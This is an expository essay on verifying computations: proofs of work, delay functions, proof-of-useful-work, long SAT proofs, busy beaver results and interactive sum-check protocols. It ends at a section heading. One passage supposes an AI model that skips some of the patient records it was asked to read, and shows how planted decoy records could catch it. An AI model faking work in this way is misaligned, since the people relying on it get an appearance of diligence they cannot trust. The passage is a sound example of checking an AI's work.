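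The verifier checks that 2³ equals 16 × 13³. Both sides come to 8, so it accepts.

To show that such a protocol is sound, cryptographers describe an extractor, an algorithm that can run the prover's program, save its state and rewind it. The extractor lets the prover answer challenge 3, rewinds it to just after its first message, and sends challenge 5. The prover now computes 4 + 35 = 39 and answers 6, the remainder after division by 11. The two answers differ by 3 and the two challenges by 2, so 2w must leave the remainder 3, and w = 7. Any program that can answer two challenges after the same first message therefore contains enough information to work out w. A prover that doesn't know w can prepare for only one of the 11 challenges, and in a group of realistic size its chance of success is negligible. A real verifier can't rewind the prover, and the extractor is used only in the argument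 that the protocol is sound.

This establishes something about the prover that claim B does not, but it does not show how the prover got w. The prover may have stolen it. More often, the prover chose w first and computed the public number from it, so it never had to solve the hard problem.

The definition is also of limited use here because, when M runs in polynomial time, every prover counts as knowing M's trace, even one that has never run M. A machine counts as knowing anything that an extractor can quickly compute with its help, and the extractor can compute this trace by running M itself.

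### Making shortcuts too expensive

If running M were the only feasible way to get y, a proof of claim B would also be evidence that somebody had run M. Protocols for claim C use calculations chosen for this property, and each relies on the assumption that no shortcut exists. They also need a fresh, unpredictable challenge, or the prover could do the work once and present it many times.

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed that email senders first compute a "moderately hard, but not intractable" function. This was the first proof of work. One candidate function was finding square roots modulo a prime. If the prime has 1,000 binary digits, the usual methods take at least about 1,000 multiplications, while the recipient can check the root with one. The work is trivial for someone who sends ten messages a day, but it adds up for someone who sends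 ten million. The scheme depends on nobody having a much faster way to find the roots.

Hashcash, which Adam Back introduced in 1997, instead uses a hash function, which turns any string into a fixed number of random-looking bits. As Komargodski and colleagues explain, the verifier sends a random challenge, and the prover looks for a string that gives a hash with t leading zeros when appended to the challenge. If t is 20, this takes about a million attempts on average, but the verifier can check the result by computing one hash. Bitcoin uses the same idea. The assumption here is that the hash function behaves like a random one, so that nobody can do better than trying strings one after another.

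The evidence is statistical, because a prover that makes only 1,000 attempts has about a one in 1,000 chance of success. The verifier can reduce the role of luck by asking for 64 easier solutions with 14 leading zeros each. The expected work is still about a million attempts, but the actual number typically varies by only about an eighth. The verifier can't tell who did the work, however, since the prover could have paid somebody else.

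A verifier also can't tell how long a search took, because a thousand computers can search about a thousand times as fast as one. *Verifiable Delay Functions* (Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues, 2018) defines a kind of function that takes T steps in sequence to evaluate, even on a machine with many processors. Each input has a unique output, which anyone can check quickly because the checking time grows only as a power of the logarithm of T.

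The delay function in *Efficient verifiable delay functions* (Wesolowski, 2018) squares a number repeatedly. We can use 8051 as a toy modulus, keeping only remainders after division by it. Starting from 2, five squarings give 4, 16, 256, 1128 and 326, so the output 326 is the remainder of 2³². To check it, the verifier picks a random prime, say 5. Since 32 = 6 × 5 + 2, the prover sends 2⁶ = 64, and the verifier confirms that 64⁵ × 2² leaves the remainder 326. With a billion squarings, the output and the proof would still be one number each.

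But anyone who knows that 8051 = 83 × 97 has a shortcut. The powers of 2 modulo 8051 repeat every 82 × 96 = 7,872 steps, so they can reduce the huge exponent to a number below 7,872 and get the result of a billion squarings with fewer than 100 multiplications. The delay therefore depends on the assumption that nobody knows the factors of the modulus or has another shortcut. The short proof needs its own assumption, which *A Survey of Two Verifiable Delay Functions* (Boneh, Bünz and Fisch, 2018) compares with the one behind a similar function by Krzysztof Pietrzak. The delay is measured in steps rather than seconds, so a prover with a chip twice as fast will finish in half the time.

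### Getting the proof from useful work

Most proofs of work use electricity on calculations that nobody needs. Dwork and Naor had already hoped for a function whose evaluation would serve some other purpose. An obvious design, which pairs a useful task with a separate hash puzzle, lets a dishonest prover skip the task and solve only the puzzle. Komargodski and colleagues recount that a 2017 proposal made the prover solve many versions of a problem to prove that it had solved one, and that its inventors later withdrew their claims of usefulness.

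Their own scheme gets the proof from multiplying matrices, which accounts for most of the computing in AI systems. The prover may choose any U and V. A hash of U, V and a fresh challenge determines two noise matrices, E and F, which the prover can't predict. The prover multiplies U + E by V + F, hashes the results, and has an acceptable proof if the hash falls below a threshold. It then removes the effect of the noise to recover UV.

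If the noise were completely random, removing it would take two more full products, so an honest prover would do three times the necessary work. Komargodski and colleagues therefore make each noise matrix by multiplying an n × r matrix by an r × n one, where r is much smaller than n. With n = 10,000 and r = 100, each of the few products needed to add and remove the noise takes 10¹⁰ multiplications, 1% as many as the main product.

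This simpler noise lets the prover cheat in a new way, by setting U and V to zero so that it only has to multiply E by F, which takes little computation. To prevent this, the scheme hashes the intermediate results as well as the final product. In this example, the intermediate results form a million blocks of 100 × 100 numbers. Computing them all should take the full effort even if U and V are zero, because each block comes from multiplying two blocks that look completely random.

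The blocks aren't independent, though, and a prover might exploit the relations between them. Komargodski and colleagues conjecture that doing so would take as much computation as multiplying the matrices, but they haven't proved it. The verifier also loses the advantage of Freivalds' check, which confirms only the final product. In the basic version of the scheme, the verifier repeats the prover's multiplication.

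Even if the conjecture is true, an accepted proof shows only that somebody multiplied matrices, which may have been useless. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) examines Pearl, a blockchain that runs on this scheme. Pearl's example program for miners, who earn its currency by producing proofs, fills the matrices with random whole numbers from −64 to 64, unrelated to any AI model. Whether miners do useful work depends on what is profitable. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) finds that in some conditions the rewards act as a rebate on useful computation and increase it. That is a prediction about miners' incentives, and the verifier can't check it from a proof.

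### Exhaustive searches and work that nobody did

Claim B is sometimes enough when a prover says that it searched everywhere and found nothing, though people often want claim C. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether any of a million patient records shows a particular reaction to a drug. If it has fixed the records and written a program that recognises the reaction, a proof that the program outputs "none" on those records answers the question, whether or not the prover itself went through them.

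Whether the computation was performed does matter when a hospital asks an AI model to read its records and report anything worrying. No program defines "worrying", so there is no formal statement to prove, and the hospital has to rely on the model having read the records. A proof of work would show that somebody spent computing time, but not that they spent it reading. To check, the hospital could mix in 50 invented records with obvious problems. A model that skipped a tenth of the records at random would have only about a 0.5% chance of finding all 50. This check works only if the model can't tell the invented records from the real ones.

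Showing that a prover did not do something is harder still. The hospital may want to be sure that the prover used patient records only to prepare the schedule. But for any prover that convinces the verifier, there could be another that sends the same messages and also copies the records. The verifier's decision depends only on the messages and its own coin tosses, so it accepts both provers with the same probability. It can tell them apart only if the copying delays the replies and it knows how fast the prover should be. Stronger hardness assumptions don't help either, because they set a minimum on the prover's work and the hospital needs a maximum.

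A verifier can set an upper limit on how much computation a prover did only from facts about the prover's hardware. Suppose an inspector knows that a data centre has 1,000 chips and how fast they run. If the centre proves that it did 57 minutes' worth of work on all of them within an hour, it had at most 5% of its capacity left for anything else. But the inspector has to know precisely how much computation the work takes. One round of Strassen's method replaces eight half-size matrix products with seven. If the inspector assumed the schoolbook method and the centre used Strassen's, up to an eighth of its capacity, or 125 chips, could be free for other work. The calculation also doesn't account for chips the centre keeps in another building.

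## Why do some true claims have no short certificate?

The hospital couldn't check that a schedule was the first acceptable one in dictionary order, because the claim that no earlier schedule is acceptable has no known short certificate. Complexity theorists conjecture that many coNP claims have no short certificates, and they have proved this for some harder kinds of claim.

A claim that something doesn't exist can still have a short certificate. Suppose ten shifts each need a different nurse with the right training. If only three nurses are trained for any of four particular shifts, no assignment is possible, and a list of those shifts and nurses proves it. Philip Hall showed in 1935 that whenever no assignment exists, some group of shifts has too few trained nurses, so every impossible case of this problem has such a certificate. Nobody has found a similar theorem for scheduling rules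 in general.

Cook and Levin's method turns any claim in NP into the claim that a formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. The opposite claim, in coNP, becomes the claim that the formula is unsatisfiable. If every unsatisfiable formula had a certificate that a program could check in time polynomial in the formula's length, every true claim in coNP would have one too, and NP would equal coNP.

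Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, but proving it would also prove that P and NP differ. A program that decides a claim in polynomial time decides the opposite claim just as fast, so if P equalled NP, NP would equal coNP.

### The pigeonhole principle

In 1979 Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow restated the problem as a question about the length of proofs. They defined a proof system as any program that takes a formula and a string, runs in time polynomial in their combined length, and can be made to accept exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The string can be any length, so a table of all 2ⁿ true/false assignments to n variables counts as a proof. A formal proof in Lean also counts.

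NP equals coNP if and only if some proof system has a polynomial-length proof for every unsatisfiable formula. The program that checks those proofs would be the verifier that coNP claims seem to lack. So to show that NP and coNP differ, researchers would have to show that every possible proof system sometimes needs proofs of more than polynomial length. They began by studying weak systems.

Resolution is the best-studied weak system. It works on clauses, which are lists of variables and negated variables joined by "or". From "A or x" and "B or not x" it derives "A or B", since x must be either true or false. A refutation is a series of such steps that ends in the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. For example, "x or y" and "x or not y" give "x", while "not x or y" and "not x or not y" give "not x". Then "x" and "not x" give the empty clause, so no choice of x and y satisfies all four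 starting clauses.

The pigeonhole principle is the obvious fact that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. The formula that denies it has one variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Some of its clauses give every pigeon a hole, and the others forbid two pigeons from sharing one. With 100 holes, the formula has 10,100 variables and 505,101 clauses. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that its shortest resolution refutation grows exponentially with n. A later version of the proof, by Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi, gives a minimum of about 2^(n/20) clauses when n is large. With 1,000 holes, that is about a quadrillion clauses.

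Beame and Pitassi consider only arrangements that fill every hole with one pigeon and leave one pigeon out, and they rewrite each clause without negations. They then count how many of the starting facts "this pigeon has a hole" each clause depends on. The count is at most 1 for a starting clause and n + 1 for the empty clause, and a clause produced by resolution has a count no larger than the sum of the counts of the two clauses it combines. So some clause in the proof must depend on between a third and two thirds of these facts, and they show that such a clause contains at least about two ninths of all the variables.

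Suppose a refutation had only a few clauses this wide. Then we could place some pigeon in a hole that makes at least a tenth of the wide clauses true, which removes them. After enough placements, no wide clauses would be left. But the remaining clauses would still refute the formula for a smaller number of pigeons, and any such refutation must contain a wide clause.

People find the pigeonhole principle easy because they count, and other proof systems can also count. Cutting planes, for example, works with inequalities between variables that are 0 or 1. If x + y, y + z and x + z are each at most 1, adding the three inequalities gives 2x + 2y + 2z ≤ 3. Halving and rounding down gives x + y + z ≤ 1. Steps like these show that each hole holds at most one pigeon, so 100 holes hold at most 100, while the other clauses require at least 101. The number of steps grows only polynomially with n.

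Haken's bound therefore applies only to resolution, and the pigeonhole principle has short proofs in other systems. In 1997 Pavel Pudlák found formulas that need exponentially long proofs in cutting planes, but a stronger system has short proofs of those too. Nobody has proved that any formulas need proofs of more than polynomial length under the ordinary textbook rules for "and", "or" and "not". Even such a result would leave open whether a still stronger system has short proofs of everything.

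### Proofs of 200 terabytes and two petabytes

Researchers can't prove that long certificates are necessary, but they have produced some enormous ones. One of them settles a puzzle about triples such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². In the 1980s Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether the whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains all three numbers of a triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016) that no such split exists. The numbers up to 7,824 can be split this way, but not those up to 7,825.

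A certificate for the split up to 7,824 needs one bit per number, or 978 bytes. The proof that no split works up to 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes, about 200 billion times as much. Heule and his co-authors found it by running a SAT solver on 800 processor cores for about two days. A SAT solver looks for a way to satisfy a formula and can record its reasoning if there is none. The proof's format allows some steps that resolution doesn't, and pigeonhole formulas have short proofs in it, so the weakness of resolution alone doesn't explain the length.

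Checking this proof takes almost as much computation as finding it. The solver's two days on 800 cores add up to about 4.4 years on one core, and *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019) gives about four years of processor time for the check. A stricter check took longer. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports rebuilding the proof in 508 processor-days, converting it into a more detailed format, and checking it in 2,608 processor-days with a formally verified program. The conversion increased the proof from 175 to 389 terabytes. Once the proof is checked, nobody has to trust the solver, but someone still has to confirm that the formula expresses Graham's puzzle correctly.

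Heule and colleagues also published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes, about 3,000 times smaller than the proof. A verifier can rebuild the full proof from it, but still has to process all 200 terabytes.

The numbers from 1 to 160 can be split into five groups so that no group contains a, b and c with a + b = c, where a and b may be equal. *Schur Number Five* (2017) proves that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 161, and the proof takes up more than two petabytes even when compressed. A formally verified program checked it in about 36 years of processor time, according to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems*. *Schur Number Five* concludes that highly trustworthy programs can now check any result from a SAT solver with reasonable overhead. The overhead is reasonable compared with the solver's own work, but a verifier that reads a gigabyte per second would need 23 days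 just to read the proof once.

These are the sizes of the proofs people have found. Nobody has ruled out a one-page argument for either result, like the counting argument for the pigeonhole principle.

### Claims that provably have no short certificates

The class NEXP includes claims that some input makes a program of length n answer "yes" within 2ⁿ steps. The natural certificate for such a claim is the input together with the execution trace, which can be exponentially long. Cook's 1972 nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem implies that no other kind of certificate is always short either.

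The basic idea is to find, for every polynomial-time checker V, a claim that V gets wrong, such as "V accepts no certificate for this claim." If V accepts a certificate for it, V has accepted a false claim. Otherwise, the claim is true but V accepts no certificate for it.

Such claims are hard to keep inside NEXP. If V reads certificates of length nᵏ, a program needs about 2 to the power nᵏ steps to confirm that none of them works. NEXP allows 2 raised to some fixed power of n, but k can be arbitrarily large, so no single limit covers every checker. Stanislav Žák solved this in 1983 by delaying the contradiction until the input is long enough. He gave each checker V a range of lengths from a to b, with b exponentially larger than a, and one claim C(m) for each length m in that range.

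- For m below b, C(m) is the claim that V accepts some certificate for C(m + 1).
- C(b) is the claim that V accepts no certificate for C(a).

A program can check each claim below C(b) in exponential time if it receives the certificate that V would accept. To check C(b), it has to try every possible certificate for C(a). The number of these certificates is exponential in a, but b is large enough that the program has time to try them all.

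Suppose that V is always right, so that it accepts some certificate for a claim exactly when the claim is true. Then each claim from C(a) to C(b − 1) is true exactly when the next one is, so C(a) is true exactly when C(b) is. But C(b) is true exactly when V accepts no certificate for C(a), which means that C(a) is false. This is a contradiction, so V must be wrong about at least one of these claims. If V is sound, at least one of them is true but has no certificate that V accepts.

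This proof doesn't depend on any conjecture, but it doesn't extend to EXP, where programs get no certificate. To decide C(m) without help, a program would have to search through all of V's possible certificates for C(m + 1), which again takes too long. Hardly anyone expects NP to equal EXP, but nobody has ruled it out. If they are equal, every true claim that a program of length n stops within 2ⁿ steps has a short certificate, even though no program can decide such claims in polynomial time. So the length of a computation alone doesn't show that its result is hard to certify.

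### Programs that stop and programs that never do

Without the time limit, the claim that a program stops still has a finite certificate, the number of steps the program takes, but no general method can calculate an upper bound on that number. No other kind of certificate avoids this problem.

Suppose we could calculate a number f(n) such that every program of length n that stops has a certificate of this no longer than f(n). Then we could decide whether any program stops by testing every string up to that length as a certificate. If none passed, the program would run forever. Turing proved that no method can decide this for every program, so we can't calculate f. The argument covers every kind of certificate that a program can check, including formal proofs.

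Some programs that never stop have no certificate of any length showing that they run forever. If a sound formal system could prove this for every such program, we could decide whether any program stops by running it while searching through all possible proofs. Eventually either the program would stop or a proof that it runs forever would turn up. Turing showed that no method can decide this for every program.

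bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* describes a program that a given theory can't certify. The program, M, lists the theorems of the theory one after another and stops if it finds the theorem "M never stops". If M stopped, the theory would have proved a false statement. So if the theory is sound, M runs forever, and the theory can't prove it.

### The fifth busy beaver value

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long a small Turing machine can run before it stops. Such a machine has a fixed number of states, and a table gives its next action and state for each pair of current state and symbol read. With five states and two symbols, the table has ten entries. The busy beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps that any two-symbol machine with n states takes when it starts on a blank tape and eventually stops. The values for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

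*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that S(5) is 47,176,870. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine that stops after this many steps. The hard part was to show that every other five-state machine stops within that many steps or never stops.

There are about 16.7 trillion tables with five states, but many describe the same machine with its states renamed, or differ only in entries that the machine never uses. After removing these duplicates, the researchers had to decide whether each of the remaining 181,385,789 machines halts. They did this in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

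| What certified the result | Machines that stop | Machines that never stop |
|---|---|---|
| A run of at most 4,100 steps | 48,379,711 | – |
| A longer run, up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 | – |
| A loop in the machine's behaviour | – | 126,994,099 |
| A closed set found by a program within the Coq proof | – | 6,011,719 |
| A closed set found beforehand and written into the proof | – | 40 |
| An individual proof | – | 13 |
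| A reduction to another machine already solved | – | 24 |
| Total | 48,379,894 | 133,005,895 |

If a machine stops, its run is a certificate that it stops. These runs are usually short, and all but 12,459 of the machines stop within 130 steps.

For the machines that never stop, a proof must cover infinitely many steps. Most of them loop, either returning to an earlier configuration or repeating the same behaviour further along the tape. For most of the others, the certificate is a set of configurations that includes the starting one but none in which the machine stops. Every step from a member of the set leads to another member, so the machine never leaves the set and runs forever.

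A machine that writes 1 and moves right whenever it reads 0, and stops if it reads 1, will never stop if it starts on a blank tape. We can prove this with the set of all configurations in which the cell under the head and every cell to its right contain 0. The blank tape belongs to the set, and each step leads to another member, so the machine never reads a 1. The set is infinite, but one sentence describes it. In the Coq proof, small automata (simple machines that recognise patterns in strings) describe such sets.

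Finding such a set can be much harder than checking it. Some of the 40 sets in the proof came from weeks of brute-force search, but Coq only had to check them.

The 13 machines with individual proofs took the most human effort. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a loop only after about 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps, far too many to simulate one by one. The Coq proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long.

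The complete proof takes about 45 minutes to check on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq needs to read only the main statement and its definitions, which are in a 121-line file. Earlier work required much more trust in the researcher. For his proof of S(4), published in 1983, Allen Brady examined printouts of the last remaining machines and determined "to the author's satisfaction" that they would never stop. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev reported that only 43 five-state machines remained unsolved, but his claim was hard to check because his program consisted of about 6,000 lines of undocumented code.

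### Which small machines remain open

A sixth state makes the problem far harder. The longest-running six-state machine known takes more steps than a tower of powers of 2 whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. Nobody could write down its execution trace, but Blanchard and colleagues report a Coq proof that it stops. Such a proof works by deriving rules that summarise huge numbers of steps.

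The bbchallenge wiki, where contributors to the project record their progress, listed these open cases in early November 2026.

| States | Symbols | Machines still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 608 |
| 3 | 3 | 4, or 6 if only formal proofs count |
| 2 | 5 | 37 |

The six-state figure counts machines as one if they are known to either all stop or all run forever. Without this grouping, 1,303 machines remain, according to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*. The grouped figure was 1,094 at the end of June. AI systems have contributed substantially to the recent progress. In October, contributors used the AI systems GPT-6 and Aristotle to produce Lean proofs for 22 of the two-state, five-symbol machines. By 3 November, another contributor had confirmed all 22 results in Coq.

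Some of the remaining machines may stay unsolved for a long time. A six-state machine called Antihydra in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303. The machine stops if, at any point, there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Among the first ten numbers, seven are even and three are odd. If later numbers are odd about half the time, the machine will almost certainly never stop, but nobody can prove this.

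Blanchard and colleagues report an estimate that Antihydra's chance of ever stopping is below one in 10 to the power of 200 million. The estimate treats the sequence as random, which it isn't, and they warn that poor models of this kind have predicted that a machine would certainly stop when it provably never does. So even an estimate this small can't serve as a certificate that Antihydra never stops.

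In *At the Limits of Computability*, Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) used a system based on Google's Gemini models to find similar arithmetic rules for eleven other six-state machines, and proved in Lean that the rules are exact. This replaces a question about each Turing machine with an equivalent question about numbers, which is still open.

Machines with more states can encode famous problems. One 25-state machine searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is that no such number exists, so proving the value of S(25) would also require settling the conjecture.

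With still more states, a machine can search for a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZFC is consistent, the machine never stops, but ZFC can't prove this, because Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The smallest known machine whose behaviour ZFC can't settle had 7,910 states in 2016 and 432 in August 2025. In October 2026 four contributors, most of them with help from AI models, reduced this to 215, according to the bbchallenge wiki's *Logical independence*. Stronger axioms can prove that this machine never stops, but a verifier then has to trust those axioms, and they can't settle the behaviour of some other machine.

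### Which obstacles might yield to questions

All the results so far concern a verifier that receives a fixed string and checks it without using randomness. Letting this verifier ask questions would not help, because the prover could predict every question and write down the whole conversation in advance as a certificate. Random questions remove only some of the obstacles.

| Claim | Does every true claim have a short certificate? | Can a polynomial-time verifier check it by asking random questions? |
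|---|---|---|
| This formula is unsatisfiable (coNP) | Probably not, but nobody has proved it | Yes, with one prover |
| This program of length n stops within 2ⁿ steps (EXP) | Probably not, but nobody has proved it | With one prover only if EXP equals PSPACE, but with two provers always |
| Some input makes this program answer "yes" within 2ⁿ steps (NEXP) | No | With one prover only if NEXP equals PSPACE, but with two provers always |
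| This program stops at some point (RE) | No, and no computable limit on length exists | Only with two provers that share quantum entanglement |
| This program never stops | No, and some true claims have no certificate of any length | No |

The size of the Pythagorean triples proof is thus an obstacle only if the verifier requires a certificate. One sufficiently powerful prover could convince a much weaker verifier of the same result by answering a modest number of random questions, if the verifier accepts a tiny chance of error. But asking questions can't give the verifier a general way to confirm that programs never stop. Any claim that these provers can establish belongs to RE. If "this program never stops" also belonged to RE, we could solve the halting problem, which is undecidable, by searching for confirmation of both answers at once.

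## How can asking random questions replace a long certificate?

A prover can sometimes show that something doesn't exist by answering random questions, even when nobody knows a short certificate for the claim. One of the first examples involves graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other, and the list of new names is a certificate that they are isomorphic. To show that two graphs are not isomorphic, a prover has to rule out every renaming. Graphs with 100 points have 100! renamings, a number with 158 digits, and nobody has found a kind of short certificate that works for every non-isomorphic pair.

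In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published a way to check this claim with questions:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It renames that graph's points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph the verifier started from.

A hexagon is a graph with six points and six lines, where every point lies on two lines. The same is true of a pair of separate triangles. However the verifier renames the points, the hexagon stays in one piece and the triangles stay in two, so the prover can always answer correctly. Large graphs can be much harder to tell apart, but a powerful enough prover can do it by trying every renaming.

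If the graphs are isomorphic, a random renaming of one is just as likely to produce any given result as a random renaming of the other. The verifier's message then contains no information about the coin, so no prover can do better than guess. The chance of guessing correctly in all 20 rounds is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

This protocol fails if the prover can see the coin. Goldwasser and Sipser's result implies that the claim also has a proof with public coins, which works by counting. Suppose the graphs have n points and no symmetries, so each has n! different renamed copies. Together they have 2 × n! copies if they are not isomorphic, but only n! if they are. The verifier picks a random hash function and a random target value, then asks the prover for a copy that hashes to the target and the renaming that produced it. The prover can find one almost twice as often when there are twice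 as many copies, so after enough rounds the verifier can tell whether the graphs are isomorphic.

### Why the verifier needs both questions and coins

As the last section explained, a verifier with predictable questions can check only claims in NP. If the verifier in the graph protocol took its coin tosses from a published list, a prover could copy the 20 correct answers from that list, whether or not the graphs were isomorphic.

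Randomness without questions also seems to add little. A verifier can toss coins while it checks a fixed certificate, and Freivalds' check of a matrix product shows that this can save time. But complexity theorists conjecture that any claim a verifier can check this way in polynomial time also has an ordinary NP certificate. The advantage comes from asking random questions one at a time, because the prover must commit to each answer before it learns the next question.

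### The sum-check protocol

The graph protocol relies on a special property of graphs. In 1989 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a much more general method, the sum-check protocol. The prover claims that the values of a polynomial g in n variables add up to K over all 2ⁿ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. All calculations use remainders after division by a prime p, and no variable appears in g with an exponent above d.

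1. The prover sends a polynomial s₁(X). It claims that s₁(X) is the sum of g(X, x₂, …, xₙ) over all 0/1 values of x₂ to xₙ.
2. The verifier checks that s₁ has degree at most d and that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = K. It then picks a random number r₁ from 0 to p − 1 and sends it to the prover.
3. The prover now has to show that g(r₁, x₂, …, xₙ) adds up to s₁(r₁). This claim has the same form as the first but one variable fewer, so they repeat the first two steps until they have replaced every variable with a random number.
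4. The verifier computes g(r₁, …, rₙ) itself and accepts only if the result equals sₙ(rₙ).

In this example, g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ and p = 97. When each input is 0 or 1, the four values of g are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the true sum is 3. The table shows an honest prover that claims 3 and a dishonest one that claims 4, when the verifier randomly picks 5 and then 7.

| Step | Honest prover | Dishonest prover |
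|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum | 3 | 4 |
| First polynomial | X + 1 | 2X + 1 |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Its value at r₁ = 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Second polynomial | 5 − 4X | 5 + X |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Its value at r₂ = 7 | −23 | 12 |
| g(5, 7), computed by the verifier | −23 | −23 |
| Outcome | Accept | Reject |

(Modulo 97, −23 is the same as 74.)

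The dishonest prover can't send X + 1, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. It sends 2X + 1 instead, which agrees with X + 1 only at X = 0. If the verifier had picked 0, both polynomials would have given 1, so the prover's next claim would have been true and it could have finished honestly. But the verifier picked 5, so the prover has to defend 11 when the true value is 6. If it returned to the honest polynomial 5 − 4X, the verifier would reject, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, not 11. So it lies again with 5 + X, which agrees with 5 − 4X only at 0. The verifier picks 7, where the two polynomials differ, and the prover fails the final check.

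Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. Here d is 1, so a false claim becomes true in either round with probability at most 1/97, and the prover escapes detection with probability at most 2/97, about 2%. For n rounds and a prime p, the bound is nd/p, which the verifier can make as small as it likes by choosing a large enough prime.

The bound depends on the degree check. Without it, the dishonest prover could begin with X + 2 − X⁹⁶. Modulo 97, X⁹⁶ is 1 for every X except 0, so this polynomial equals X + 1 everywhere except at 0, where it is 2. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, as the prover needs, and the prover's next claim is true unless the verifier picks 0. The prover would escape detection at least 96 times out of 97.

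Directly summing a polynomial g over every 0/1 assignment to its 100 variables means adding 2¹⁰⁰ terms, about 10³⁰. With sum-check, the verifier reads 100 single-variable polynomials and evaluates g once. If g has degree at most 1,000 in each variable and the arithmetic is done modulo a prime just above 2¹⁰⁰, the chance of accepting a false sum is below 10⁻²⁵.

### Turning formulas into polynomials

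To use sum-check on a logical claim, the verifier first converts the formula into a polynomial, a step called arithmetisation. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. The polynomial in the example is the arithmetisation of "x₁ or x₂", and it sums to 3 because three of the four assignments satisfy that formula.

A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its polynomial adds up to 0. The verifier has to use a prime p larger than 2ⁿ, since otherwise a formula with exactly p satisfying assignments would also give 0. Any claim in coNP can be put in this form. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) illustrates this with the claim that no route visits every point of a network exactly once.

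Merlin can therefore convince King Arthur that no peaceful seating plan exists for his 150 knights. The formula has one variable for each pairing of a knight with a chair, 22,500 in all, and Merlin answers one question for each variable. This is tedious but far shorter than checking all 150! arrangements.

Polynomials help because they make rare exceptions easy to find. Suppose a prover claims that "x₁ and x₂ and … and x₁₀₀" is unsatisfiable. The only counterexample is the assignment that makes every variable true, so a verifier that tried random assignments would almost certainly miss it. The corresponding polynomial is the product x₁x₂…x₁₀₀, which can be evaluated at numbers such as 5 that have no meaning in the original formula. If the verifier picks random numbers modulo a large prime, this product is nonzero unless one of them happens to be 0.

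The verifier needs a formula's text to convert it. Arithmetisation therefore fails if part of the claim depends on an oracle, such as a human judge, that gives answers but has no known internal description.

### From counting to winning strategies

Claims in PSPACE can alternate between "there is" and "for every". For example, a player can force a win in a game if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is another move, and so on until the player wins. A complete written strategy must include an answer to every sequence of replies, so it can be exponentially long.

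Within weeks of the sum-check result, Adi Shamir extended the method to claims containing "for every x" and "there is an x". "For every x" holds if the formula is true both for x = 0 and for x = 1, so the verifier multiplies the two values, as for "and". For "there is an x", it combines them by the rule for "or". Both rules include a product, which can double the exponents of the remaining variables. With 100 variables, the exponent of the first variable could reach 2⁹⁹, and the prover would have to send a polynomial with too many coefficients for the verifier to read.

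Alexander Shen published a simple solution called degree reduction, which replaces every power of a variable with the variable itself. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, this doesn't change the polynomial's values at 0 and 1. It does change the values at other numbers, so the prover and verifier need an extra round to check the replacement.

Take the claim that for every x there is a y such that exactly one of them is true. The polynomial x + y − 2xy is 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1, and 0 when both or neither are. At y = 0 and y = 1 it equals x and 1 − x, so "there is a y" gives x + (1 − x) − x(1 − x), or 1 − x + x². Degree reduction turns this into 1 − x + x, which is simply 1. "For every x" then gives 1 × 1 = 1, so the claim is true. The verifier checks these steps in reverse:

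1. The prover sends the constant polynomial 1. The verifier confirms that 1 × 1 = 1 and picks x = 5, where the reduced polynomial should equal 1.
2. The prover sends the polynomial before reduction, 1 − X + X². The verifier reduces it itself, confirms that the result is 1 at X = 5, and picks a new value, x = 3. The unreduced polynomial is 7 there.
3. The prover sends x + y − 2xy with x = 3, which is 3 − 5Y. Its values at 0 and 1 are 3 and −2, and the rule for "or" gives 3 − 2 + 6 = 7, as required. The verifier picks y = 4, where the polynomial is −17.
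4. The verifier computes 3 + 4 − 24 = −17 from the original formula and accepts.

A claim with 100 variables needs about 5,000 rounds, because the verifier has to reduce every remaining variable after each "for every" or "there is". The number of rounds is still polynomial, and quantified formulas can express every claim in PSPACE. The result is IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of claims that have interactive proofs.

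### Limits on the prover and on the number of rounds

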